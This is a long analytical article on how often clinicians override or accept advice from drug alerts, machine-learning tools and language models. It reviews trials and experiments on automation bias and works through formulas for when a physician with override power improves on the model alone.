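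The trial involved nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals, most of them physicians in training. For half of them, an order that would combine the two drugs triggered a nearly hard stop. Strom and Schinnar (2011) explain in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that a clinician could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the risk, as was usual at the hospitals.

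The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group. In the control group, the software logged 148 occasions when the alert would have appeared but didn't show it, and 13.5% of those met the same definition of success.

The hospital's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold such an obviously useful alert from the control group. After six months it stopped the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had a needed treatment delayed or withheld. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. None of the four was harmed, according to Penn Medicine, but the alerts in that group concerned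 only 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected.

The trial counted every abandoned order as a success, even if the patient needed the drug. It also didn't establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The hospitals kept the pharmacist's phone call. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, which is sometimes the right treatment, for instance in people with HIV.

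The trial is useful for the argument about physicians' authority because physicians could still override the software. A phone call would have released the drug, yet patients who needed it went without. Requiring extra effort discourages good overrides as well as bad ones, and the software can't detect which kind it has discouraged.

The effect was also greatest in the first three months and then declined. Ray and colleagues associate a similar pattern with fatigue, but 55 clinicians triggered the 194 alerts, an average of fewer than four each, so this alert alone is very unlikely to have caused fatigue. The clinicians may have learned how to get around it.

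### Newer tools in ordinary care

Override rates for machine-learning tools look lower than those for drug alerts, but few studies report them. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, and only four gave an override rate, between 12% and 38%. Six reported how often clinicians used the tool, which ranged from 45% to 89% of eligible cases. Three-quarters of the studies tested the software on past records, so clinicians had no recommendations to override. Four results are too few to show that clinicians trust machine-learning tools more than drug alerts, especially if hospitals where a tool failed are less likely to publish.

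Machine learning can also decide when to show a drug alert. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested MedGuard, a system that flags prescriptions that don't fit the patient's recorded diagnoses. It raised about 10,000 alerts across 438,596 prescriptions (2.28%), and clinicians accepted 56.55% of them. The paper contrasts this with override rates of 46% to 96% for older systems, but clinicians still rejected about 43% of MedGuard's alerts, just below that range. On a hospital ward using MedAware, a similar product, clinicians rejected 57% of alerts, well within the range for older systems. MedAware raised alerts for only 0.4% of prescriptions, though, so the main advantage of such systems may be fewer interruptions.

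Clinicians could accept a MedGuard alert either by changing the prescription or by adding a missing diagnosis to the record. Adding a diagnosis may be useful, but it doesn't change the drug the patient gets.

The most detailed results for a language model come from the Kenyan primary-care trial that Ranji cited against the JAMA essay. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested Penda Health's AI Consult with 103 clinical officers and found that it did not reduce treatment failures. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, so the results are not direct evidence about physicians. A panel of six family physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had issued a red alert, its most serious kind, and rated 918 of its responses as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

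The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The override rate is 23% if partly following the advice counts as accepting it, and 80% if it counts as overriding. Either choice is defensible, but a study that published only one figure would give a very different impression from one that published only the other.

The earlier formula gives the minimum number of sound recommendations that the officers rejected. The panel withheld its approval from only 82 of the 1,000 responses. Even if all 82 were among the 232 that officers rejected outright, the other 150 rejections (about 65%) went against advice that the panel considered safe and appropriate. Those rejections were not necessarily wrong, because a patient can have more than one appropriate treatment.

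The panel was more critical than this suggests, judging the officers' response to the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the 716 they had followed some or all of it. Presumably many of them left out a part that mattered. But the reviewers were working from records and may not have known an officer's reason for leaving something out, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test.

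These results give some support to a reply Emanuel could make to Ranji, that clinicians wasted the model's good advice. Agweyu and colleagues say that uneven use of the system may have weakened its effect on patients. But treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in either group, so even perfect adherence could not have lowered that rate by much. The trial used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, and gave officers no incentive to follow the advice.

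Penda's earlier study of the same system shows how much a clinic can change such figures. Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, or how often clinicians left a red alert unresolved. For comparison, the model also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see its advice. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than those who didn't. Korom and colleagues note that the clinicians who saw the alerts might have missed them, not read them or deliberately rejected them. The rate fell substantially after Penda introduced weekly coaching by colleagues and discussed real cases in which following a red alert had improved care. If coaching can change so many responses, clinicians probably hadn't thought through and rejected the model's advice in many of the earlier cases.

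The silent comparison also helps check acceptance rates. Some clinicians correct a prescription or add a missing test without seeing any advice, and a simple acceptance rate counts those changes as accepted advice. Single-arm studies such as the MedGuard one can't distinguish them from changes prompted by the software.

There is still no good data on how often physicians override language models in ordinary care. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month hospital pilot with 28 senior physicians. Eighteen used the model every day and five gave up after trying it, but a physician can use a model daily and still reject most of its suggestions. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* covers 550 cases in rural Kenyan newborn units. Experts rated 75% of the recommendations correct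 and another 15% partly correct. To judge the human supervision, we would need to know what staff did with the remaining 10%.

Some hospitals have begun to ask physicians directly whether they agree with an alert. In *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues describe a model that flags hospital patients at high risk of dying, so that their physicians will discuss the goals of care with them. Physicians who receive the alert can mark whether they agree with it, which distinguishes disagreement from inattention in a way that a closed pop-up can't. Hospitals still need a separate record of what the physician did next, because a physician may agree that a patient is likely to die but have already discussed the goals of care the day before.

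## How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Reviewers rarely scrutinize accepted advice as closely as overrides. If a physician follows a wrong recommendation, the order looks like any other, and the error may go unnoticed. Researchers therefore study acceptance mainly through experiments. They choose cases with known answers, plant errors in some of the advice, and compare clinicians' decisions when the advice contains an error and when it doesn't.

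Suppose physicians diagnose 70% of a set of cases correctly on their own, 85% with right advice from software and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with no advice, and by 35 compared with right advice. The 35-point difference includes the 15 points that right advice adds. If an experiment leaves out unaided decisions, researchers can measure only the 35-point difference.

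The most informative experiments record each clinician's own answer first, and then count how many right answers the wrong advice overturns.

### Early experiments with images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

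| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Accuracy fell sharply, even among the most experienced radiologists. But the researchers did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated wrongly anyway. Matching the exact category is also a strict test. Confusing categories 1 and 2, for example, does the woman no harm, because both send her back to routine screening.

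*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants with and without AI. They reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a model's ordinary predictions and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

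Without predictions, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Ordinary predictions raised this by 2.9 points and biased ones lowered it by 11.3. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions, which regulators had recommended as protection against a model's errors. With explanations, ordinary predictions raised accuracy by 4.4 points and biased ones lowered it by 9.1, though the smaller loss could easily be due to chance. Accuracy still fell even though the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

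Software can also mislead clinicians by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's NHS examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They looked at those cancers less often and for less time when using AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The experiment was small, and the researchers chose mammograms with unusually many AI errors.

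### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether wrong recommendations from a language model mislead physicians even when they have been trained in AI. Qazi and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, which included evaluating a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual references. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, on Veeva, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says that trained doctors should be able to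 identify them.

Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the group with planted errors scored 14.0 points lower overall and 18.3 points lower on participants' first-choice diagnosis alone.

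The effect of a single wrong recommendation was probably larger than that. If the scores average all six cases, and only the three altered ones lowered them, scores in those three were about 28 points lower. Consulting the model was also optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, so the scores include people who never saw the advice and couldn't have been misled by it.

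The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough by itself to protect physicians from accepting wrong advice. The training may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether prompts could add protection.

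### The same mistake from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that any wrong information would have the effect Qazi and colleagues found. A physician who heard the same mistaken diagnosis from a colleague would also do worse, so in their view the trial is not evidence that physicians are especially susceptible to wrong advice from machines.

Both groups in the trial received advice from ChatGPT and differed only in whether that advice contained planted errors. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of the errors, but not how much of that effect was due to the advice coming from a machine.

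To separate the two, a trial would need two more groups, which would receive the same right and wrong recommendations, word for word, under a colleague's name. Let *A* be the loss when wrong advice replaces right advice from an AI, and *C* the same loss when the advice seems to come from a colleague. The part specific to automation is then

*A* − *C*.

If physicians lose 14 points whether the wrong advice comes from the machine or from a colleague, there is no automation bias in the strict sense. If they lose only 9 points when it comes from a colleague, the other 5 come from their attitude to the machine. Adding a fifth group that gets no advice would show how much of each loss comes from being misled and how much from not having good advice.

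Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both groups of physicians much less accurate, and the label did not significantly affect their accuracy.

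This supports the objection, though not conclusively. Each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between *A* and *C*. It also tested only the effect of the label. Testing whether a language model's fluent wording adds to that effect would require another group of physicians, who would receive the mistake in a colleague's ordinary words.

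Even if *A* and *C* turn out to be equal, wrong advice from software may do more harm in practice. Gaube et al. note that physicians usually ask a colleague after looking at the case themselves, and can then discuss it. Software may show its answer before the physician has formed a view, and usually can't discuss it. A fault in a widely used model can also affect patients in every hospital that uses it, whereas a colleague's misconception affects the patients of a few physicians. The objection is therefore a good reason to be careful with the term "automation bias", but it gives little reason to worry less about wrong advice.

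### When patients' outcomes contradict the software

Physicians in these experiments had to spot an error from a single case. In practice, they may also see their patients' outcomes, which gives them a chance to discover that a system is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that chance in two experiments, with 105 and 118 participants.

The physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". For each patient, they decided whether to give a drug that was still in development and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

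In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct effectiveness rating on the study's scale was the difference, 50. In the second experiment, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Useful drug: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% |
| Useful drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
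| Useless drug: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The label alone largely determined who got the drug. In the first experiment, physicians treated about ten fewer of the 30 "less sensitive" patients than of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 points, about five of those patients failed to recover because of a meaningless label.

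The physicians' choices also limited what they could learn. A physician who treats 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients leaves only about three of them untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. The physician sees many treated patients recover and concludes that the drug works especially well in that group. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment physicians left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still rated a useless drug at 47.

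Vinas and colleagues had no group that treated patients without labels, so the AI may not have caused the belief that a useless drug worked. People often form that belief when most patients recover anyway. The difference between the labels is better evidence of the AI's influence, but the team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public in a study that did not attribute the classification to an AI. That fits the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that people trust authoritative information in general.

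The task was also much simpler than medicine. The physicians had no histories, test results or knowledge of the disease, and no information about whether anyone had validated the AI. Most doctors would reasonably assume that a classification supplied with a drug had some basis. Even so, immediate results from 60 patients weren't enough, though physicians normally get far less feedback about a new tool.

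### Errors corrected and errors introduced

Almost any tool will look dangerous in an experiment where most of its advice is deliberately wrong. To find out whether a tool helps overall, researchers have to count the mistakes it corrects as well as those it introduces. Three studies from 2026 did this with systems whose errors arose naturally rather than being planted by researchers.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the model's answer and its sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from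 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with the model.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and to repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one method of sequencing a tumour's DNA. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert switched to the AI's side of 25%. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one.

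Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested their own system, PulmoFoundation, with eight pathologists. Each diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without it, at least four weeks apart and in random order. Accuracy was 83.2% without the system and 91.7% with it.

| Study | Assisted decisions | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Corrected per error introduced |
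|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 560 | 29 | 38 | 0.8 |
| Chanda and colleagues | 736 | 110 | 23 | 4.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | 5,264 | 477 | 32 | 14.9 |

The quality of the advice probably explains much of the difference. PulmoFoundation was wrong in 2.3% of the assisted readings, while the AI in Rosbach's experiment was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

Rosbach's result is less bad than the table suggests, because the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. Without time pressure, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. An estimate can get closer to the truth and still fall on the wrong side of the 25% minimum. If the real figure is 28%, an expert who guesses 45% alone and 23% with the AI has cut the error from 17 points to 5, but now counts as wrong. The smaller average error matters more if the laboratory uses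 the estimate itself, and less if it only checks that the estimate exceeds the minimum.

Some of the 67 changes might also have happened without the AI, since people who estimate the same image twice rarely give the same number. Such changes can be common. In the PulmoFoundation trial, pathologists switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in 12 of the 32 introduced errors. In nearly all of the other 20, the AI showed the correct diagnosis, so it can't have suggested the error.

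### What counts as accepting wrong advice

Clinicians who agree with wrong advice have not always been misled by it. When the AI model PulmoFoundation was wrong, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of 120 readings (77.5%). In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, presumably because cases the software gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. The other 12 readings went from right to wrong.

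Dividing those 12 readings by all 5,264 gives 0.2%, but this is just as misleading as a measure of vigilance, because in most readings the AI was right and the pathologist had no wrong advice to resist. The fair denominator is the number of readings in which the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right when working alone. Based on the published figures, there were at most 39 of these, so the pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis in at least 31% of them.

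Chanda and colleagues report that when the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%). Rosbach and colleagues instead divide by all assisted decisions. Calculated that way, the same 17 cases come to 2%, compared with 7% in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment.

PulmoFoundation's very good record therefore doesn't show that its users were especially good at catching its errors. They may have been about as easy to mislead as the dermatology physicians, but had far fewer errors to catch. This is what critics of the override fear, because a physician who gives up about a third of their correct answers when the software contradicts them is an unreliable safeguard, even if the overall results are good.

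### Citations, experience and time pressure

Citations both helped and harmed physicians' decisions in the dermatology experiment, though they might seem a better protection than the explanations in Jabbour's study because physicians can read the sources. When the model was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one citation supported it, and in 34.0% if they thought none did. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 92% of cases without a supporting citation, but in only 34.8% with one. The 34.8% figure is based on only 23 cases.

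The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so part of the pattern may exist because physicians who already found an answer convincing were more likely to see support for it. Giving weight to a citation was also reasonable. In the disagreements where either the physician or the model was right and a citation seemed to support the model, the model was right in 121 of 144. In the other 23, following the model would have meant replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues used Llama-4 Scout, an open model that stronger ones have since overtaken, and a better model would presumably have produced fewer of these cases.

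Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement, particularly if a language model explained it.

Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, very experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones when given wrong suggestions. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiologists in training chose the right management for 84.0% of breast-imaging cases when the AI's estimate of cancer risk was right and 67.3% when it was wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell significantly among those early in their training but stayed stable among more advanced trainees.

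Inexperienced clinicians also have the most to gain from AI. PulmoFoundation raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 points and senior pathologists' by 4.4. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) also concludes, from other studies, that junior physicians benefit most from correct alerts and can be harmed most by incorrect ones. A hospital that withheld AI from junior clinicians to protect them from its errors would therefore lose much of the benefit.

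Skill at the particular task may matter more than years in practice. In Gaube's experiment, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians erred on both cases that came with incorrect advice. Within each group, years of experience did not significantly predict who did so.

Time pressure had a less obvious effect. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. They measured reliance by comparing how far an expert moved from the unaided estimate with how far the assisted estimate still was from the AI's. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

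Experts abandoned right answers equally often with and without the countdown (19 times each). But their resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. A countdown is also a poor imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients waiting. The participants in all these experiments worked alone, whereas in a hospital a colleague might catch an accepted error or pass it on.

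### What clinicians say about their trust

Clinicians' stated trust in AI is a poor predictor of who will follow its wrong advice. The radiologists in Gaube's experiment rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect their accuracy. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinion of the system being tested predicted how often they gave the drug.

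*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) found a similar gap in a pilot study of mostly nurses, who reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall and relied on it more when its advice was right. The dermatologists were doing what they had trained for, and advice about an image is easier to check than advice about a written case.

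### Error rates in experiments and in practice

Half of the recommendations in one arm of Qazi's trial contained planted errors. In the main part of the mammography experiment, 30% of suggestions were wrong, compared with 25% in Gaube's. Sánchez objects that 30% is far higher than the error rate of systems in clinical use.

Researchers plant this many errors because they would otherwise have too few to study. At PulmoFoundation's error rate of 2.3%, the 264 decisions in Qazi's trial would have included about six wrong recommendations. Guo and colleagues needed more than 5,000 readings to observe 120 wrong recommendations.

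The error rate can decide whether a tool helps or harms. Let *g* be the gain in accuracy from right advice and *l* the loss from wrong advice, both compared with unaided decisions, and let *w* be the share of advice that is wrong. On average, the tool changes accuracy by

(1 − *w*)*g* − *wl*,

which is above zero only when *w* is less than *g*/(*g* + *l*). In Jabbour's study, without explanations, *g* was 2.9 points and *l* was 11.3, so the break-even point is 2.9/14.2, or about 20%. Half of the AI's predictions in that experiment came from the biased model, which gives an average loss of 4.2 points. If only 5% had been biased, the same clinicians would have gained about 2.2 points.

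This assumes that clinicians respond to each error the same way however common errors are, which is doubtful. People who have seen a system be right hundreds of times may stop checking it, which would make *l* larger in practice than in an experiment. Frequent errors could make clinicians suspicious of everything the system recommends.

Some systems in use are less accurate than Sánchez's objection implies. Sánchez's review cites an evaluation of an earlier version of the Epic Sepsis Model across 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms, a higher error rate than researchers built into the advice in any of these experiments.

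To estimate the harm from accepted errors, a hospital needs to know how often its software is wrong, how often its physicians would have been right on their own in those cases, and how often they then accept the wrong advice. Suppose the software is wrong for 20 patients in 1,000, physicians alone would have been right about 10 of those, and they accept the wrong advice in 35% of those 10 cases, the rate in the dermatology experiment. Three or four patients in 1,000 would then get a wrong decision that their physician would not have made alone. If the software were wrong for 200 patients in 1,000 and the other two rates stayed the same, about 35 patients would.

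## Whether a physician who can override improves on the model alone

With the system's help, the pathologists in the PulmoFoundation trial were right in 91.7% of readings, while the system alone was right in 97.7%. The system made them more accurate, but they would have done better by accepting every diagnosis it offered. A study that only compares physicians with and without AI can't show this, because it doesn't measure the AI alone.

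### When the pair beats the model

Let *a* be the model's accuracy. Let *c* be the share of its correct recommendations that the physician wrongly overrides, and *w* the share of its wrong recommendations that the physician replaces with the right answer. The physician keeps *a*(1 − *c*) good decisions from the model and adds (1 − *a*)*w* more, so the pair's accuracy is

*a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*w*.

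This is higher than *a* under the same condition as before, which in these letters is

*w*/*c* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose a physician wrongly overrides 5% of correct recommendations (*c*) and repairs 40% of wrong ones (*w*), so *w*/*c* is 8. If the model is right 80% of the time, the physician improves on it when this ratio exceeds 4. Out of 100 recommendations, the physician keeps 76 of the 80 correct ones and repairs 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so the pair reaches 84% accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. The physician keeps about 90 of the 95 correct recommendations and repairs 2 of the 5 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to about 92%. The break-even model accuracy is *w*/(*w* + *c*), or about 89% for this physician.

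In the PulmoFoundation data, the pathologists fell far short of the required ratio. They avoided the system's error in 27 of the 120 readings where it was wrong, so *w* was at most 22.5%. Their final diagnosis was wrong in 6% to 7% of the readings where the system was right. Their ratio was therefore at most about 3.4, and they needed about 43.

Rejecting wrong advice guarantees the right decision only when there are two options, such as whether or not to order a biopsy. If the software proposes the wrong diagnosis out of dozens, the physician may reject it and choose another wrong one.

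### Unequal harms and decisions with no right answer

Like the earlier calculation, the formula treats every error as equally harmful. With the 95% model, the physician in the example introduces 4.75 errors per 100 recommendations and repairs 2. Patients are still better off overall if the average repaired error would have done more than about 2.4 times as much harm as the average introduced one.

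In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) weigh false positives and false negatives separately, and the relative weights affect the treatment threshold. Two equally accurate physicians can therefore do different amounts of good.

Some decisions have no single correct answer, so accuracy isn't defined for them. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) gives the example of a two-centimetre nodule found by chance in a patient's upper lung. An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come back, a PET scan for someone reluctant to have an invasive procedure, and repeated imaging for someone who doesn't have long to live. Researchers can still score the answers against an expert list, but if the list favours biopsy, a physician who respects a patient's wish to avoid one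 will add to *c*.

### Experiments in many fields

The JAMA essay by Emanuel and colleagues relies on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The meta-analysis compared each human-AI pair with the human alone and with whichever of the two did better alone, and measured the differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*).

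Human-AI pairs did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which was better alone. Pairs beat both when humans outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when it outperformed humans (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in physician override.

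Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one set of experiments in which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was 73% accurate in both tasks, so *w*/*c* has to exceed 2.7 for overrides to improve on the AI alone. The people identifying birds reached 90% accuracy, so they must have repaired at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they spoiled any correct answers. The people judging hotel reviews spoiled more answers than they repaired. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If they are right, physicians may be a poor check on a model that outperforms them.

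The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about physicians than about people in general. At least 20 of the experiments were in medicine, according to Medical Economics, but many of the others tested students or people doing paid tasks online. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the human-AI pairs, because each pair is compared with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher alone, and in a small experiment that higher score is partly due to chance.

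*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update from October 2026, covers only generative AI and shares few studies with the original. AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, the pattern has now appeared with two generations of technology.

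### Two trials with GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, for the final diagnosis and for the next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

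Goh and colleagues based their six cases on real patients, and Epocrates's synopsis of the JAMA essay describes them as "real patient cases". But clinicians had selected and summarised the facts, so the physicians didn't have to question or examine anyone. The score for GPT-4 alone comes from only three attempts at the six cases. It was 16 percentage points higher than the score for physicians without AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points.

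The trial doesn't show that the physicians overrode a great deal of good advice. The researchers wrote and refined the prompt used when GPT-4 was tested alone, while the physicians typed whatever they liked, so many of them may never have received the answers that earned 92%. The formula's *a* may therefore have been lower for the physicians, regardless of *c* and *w*. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't test any of the proposed explanations, which include poor prompting and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

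The same group's second trial, whose paper discusses the lung nodule, tested how physicians manage patients rather than how they diagnose them. It gave 92 physicians five written cases and revealed the facts in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The trial therefore found no clear difference between physicians using the model and the model alone, although the margin of error is wide enough to hide a difference of seven or eight points either way.

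Graders gave credit for good answers but deducted nothing for bad ones, so a physician gained no points by deleting a dangerous suggestion from the model's plan, even though catching such errors is much of the purpose of an override. A separate analysis found little difference in harm between physicians with and without GPT-4.

### Why radiologists gained nothing on average

In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The AI used only the X-ray, and its predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing these predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, while seeing the clinical history did.

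The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions. They did better with the AI than without it when its predictions were confident, and worse when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated the two as independent when both came partly from the same image.

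The second mistake, treating shared evidence as independent, is easy to make. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, looks at a shadow and puts the chance of pneumonia at 70%, and the AI also estimates 70%. If the two estimates were based on separate evidence, the combined odds would be 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. If both were based on the same shadow, the AI's estimate would add nothing and the probability would still be 70%. According to the researchers' analysis, this mistake can make a radiologist less accurate than with no AI at all, whereas giving the AI too little weight would only lose some of its benefit.

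They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. This would still make use of radiologists' knowledge of the patient without letting the two opinions interfere with each other. But radiologists who combined the information correctly would be worth involving in many more cases, so the result doesn't show that radiologists have nothing to add.

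Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test. That average is probably better than one radiologist's view, but it can't show when a lone dissenter was right. The effect of AI also varies among clinicians, according to Harvard Medical School. A group with an average effect near zero may therefore include some radiologists whom a hospital would want to override the AI and others whom it wouldn't.

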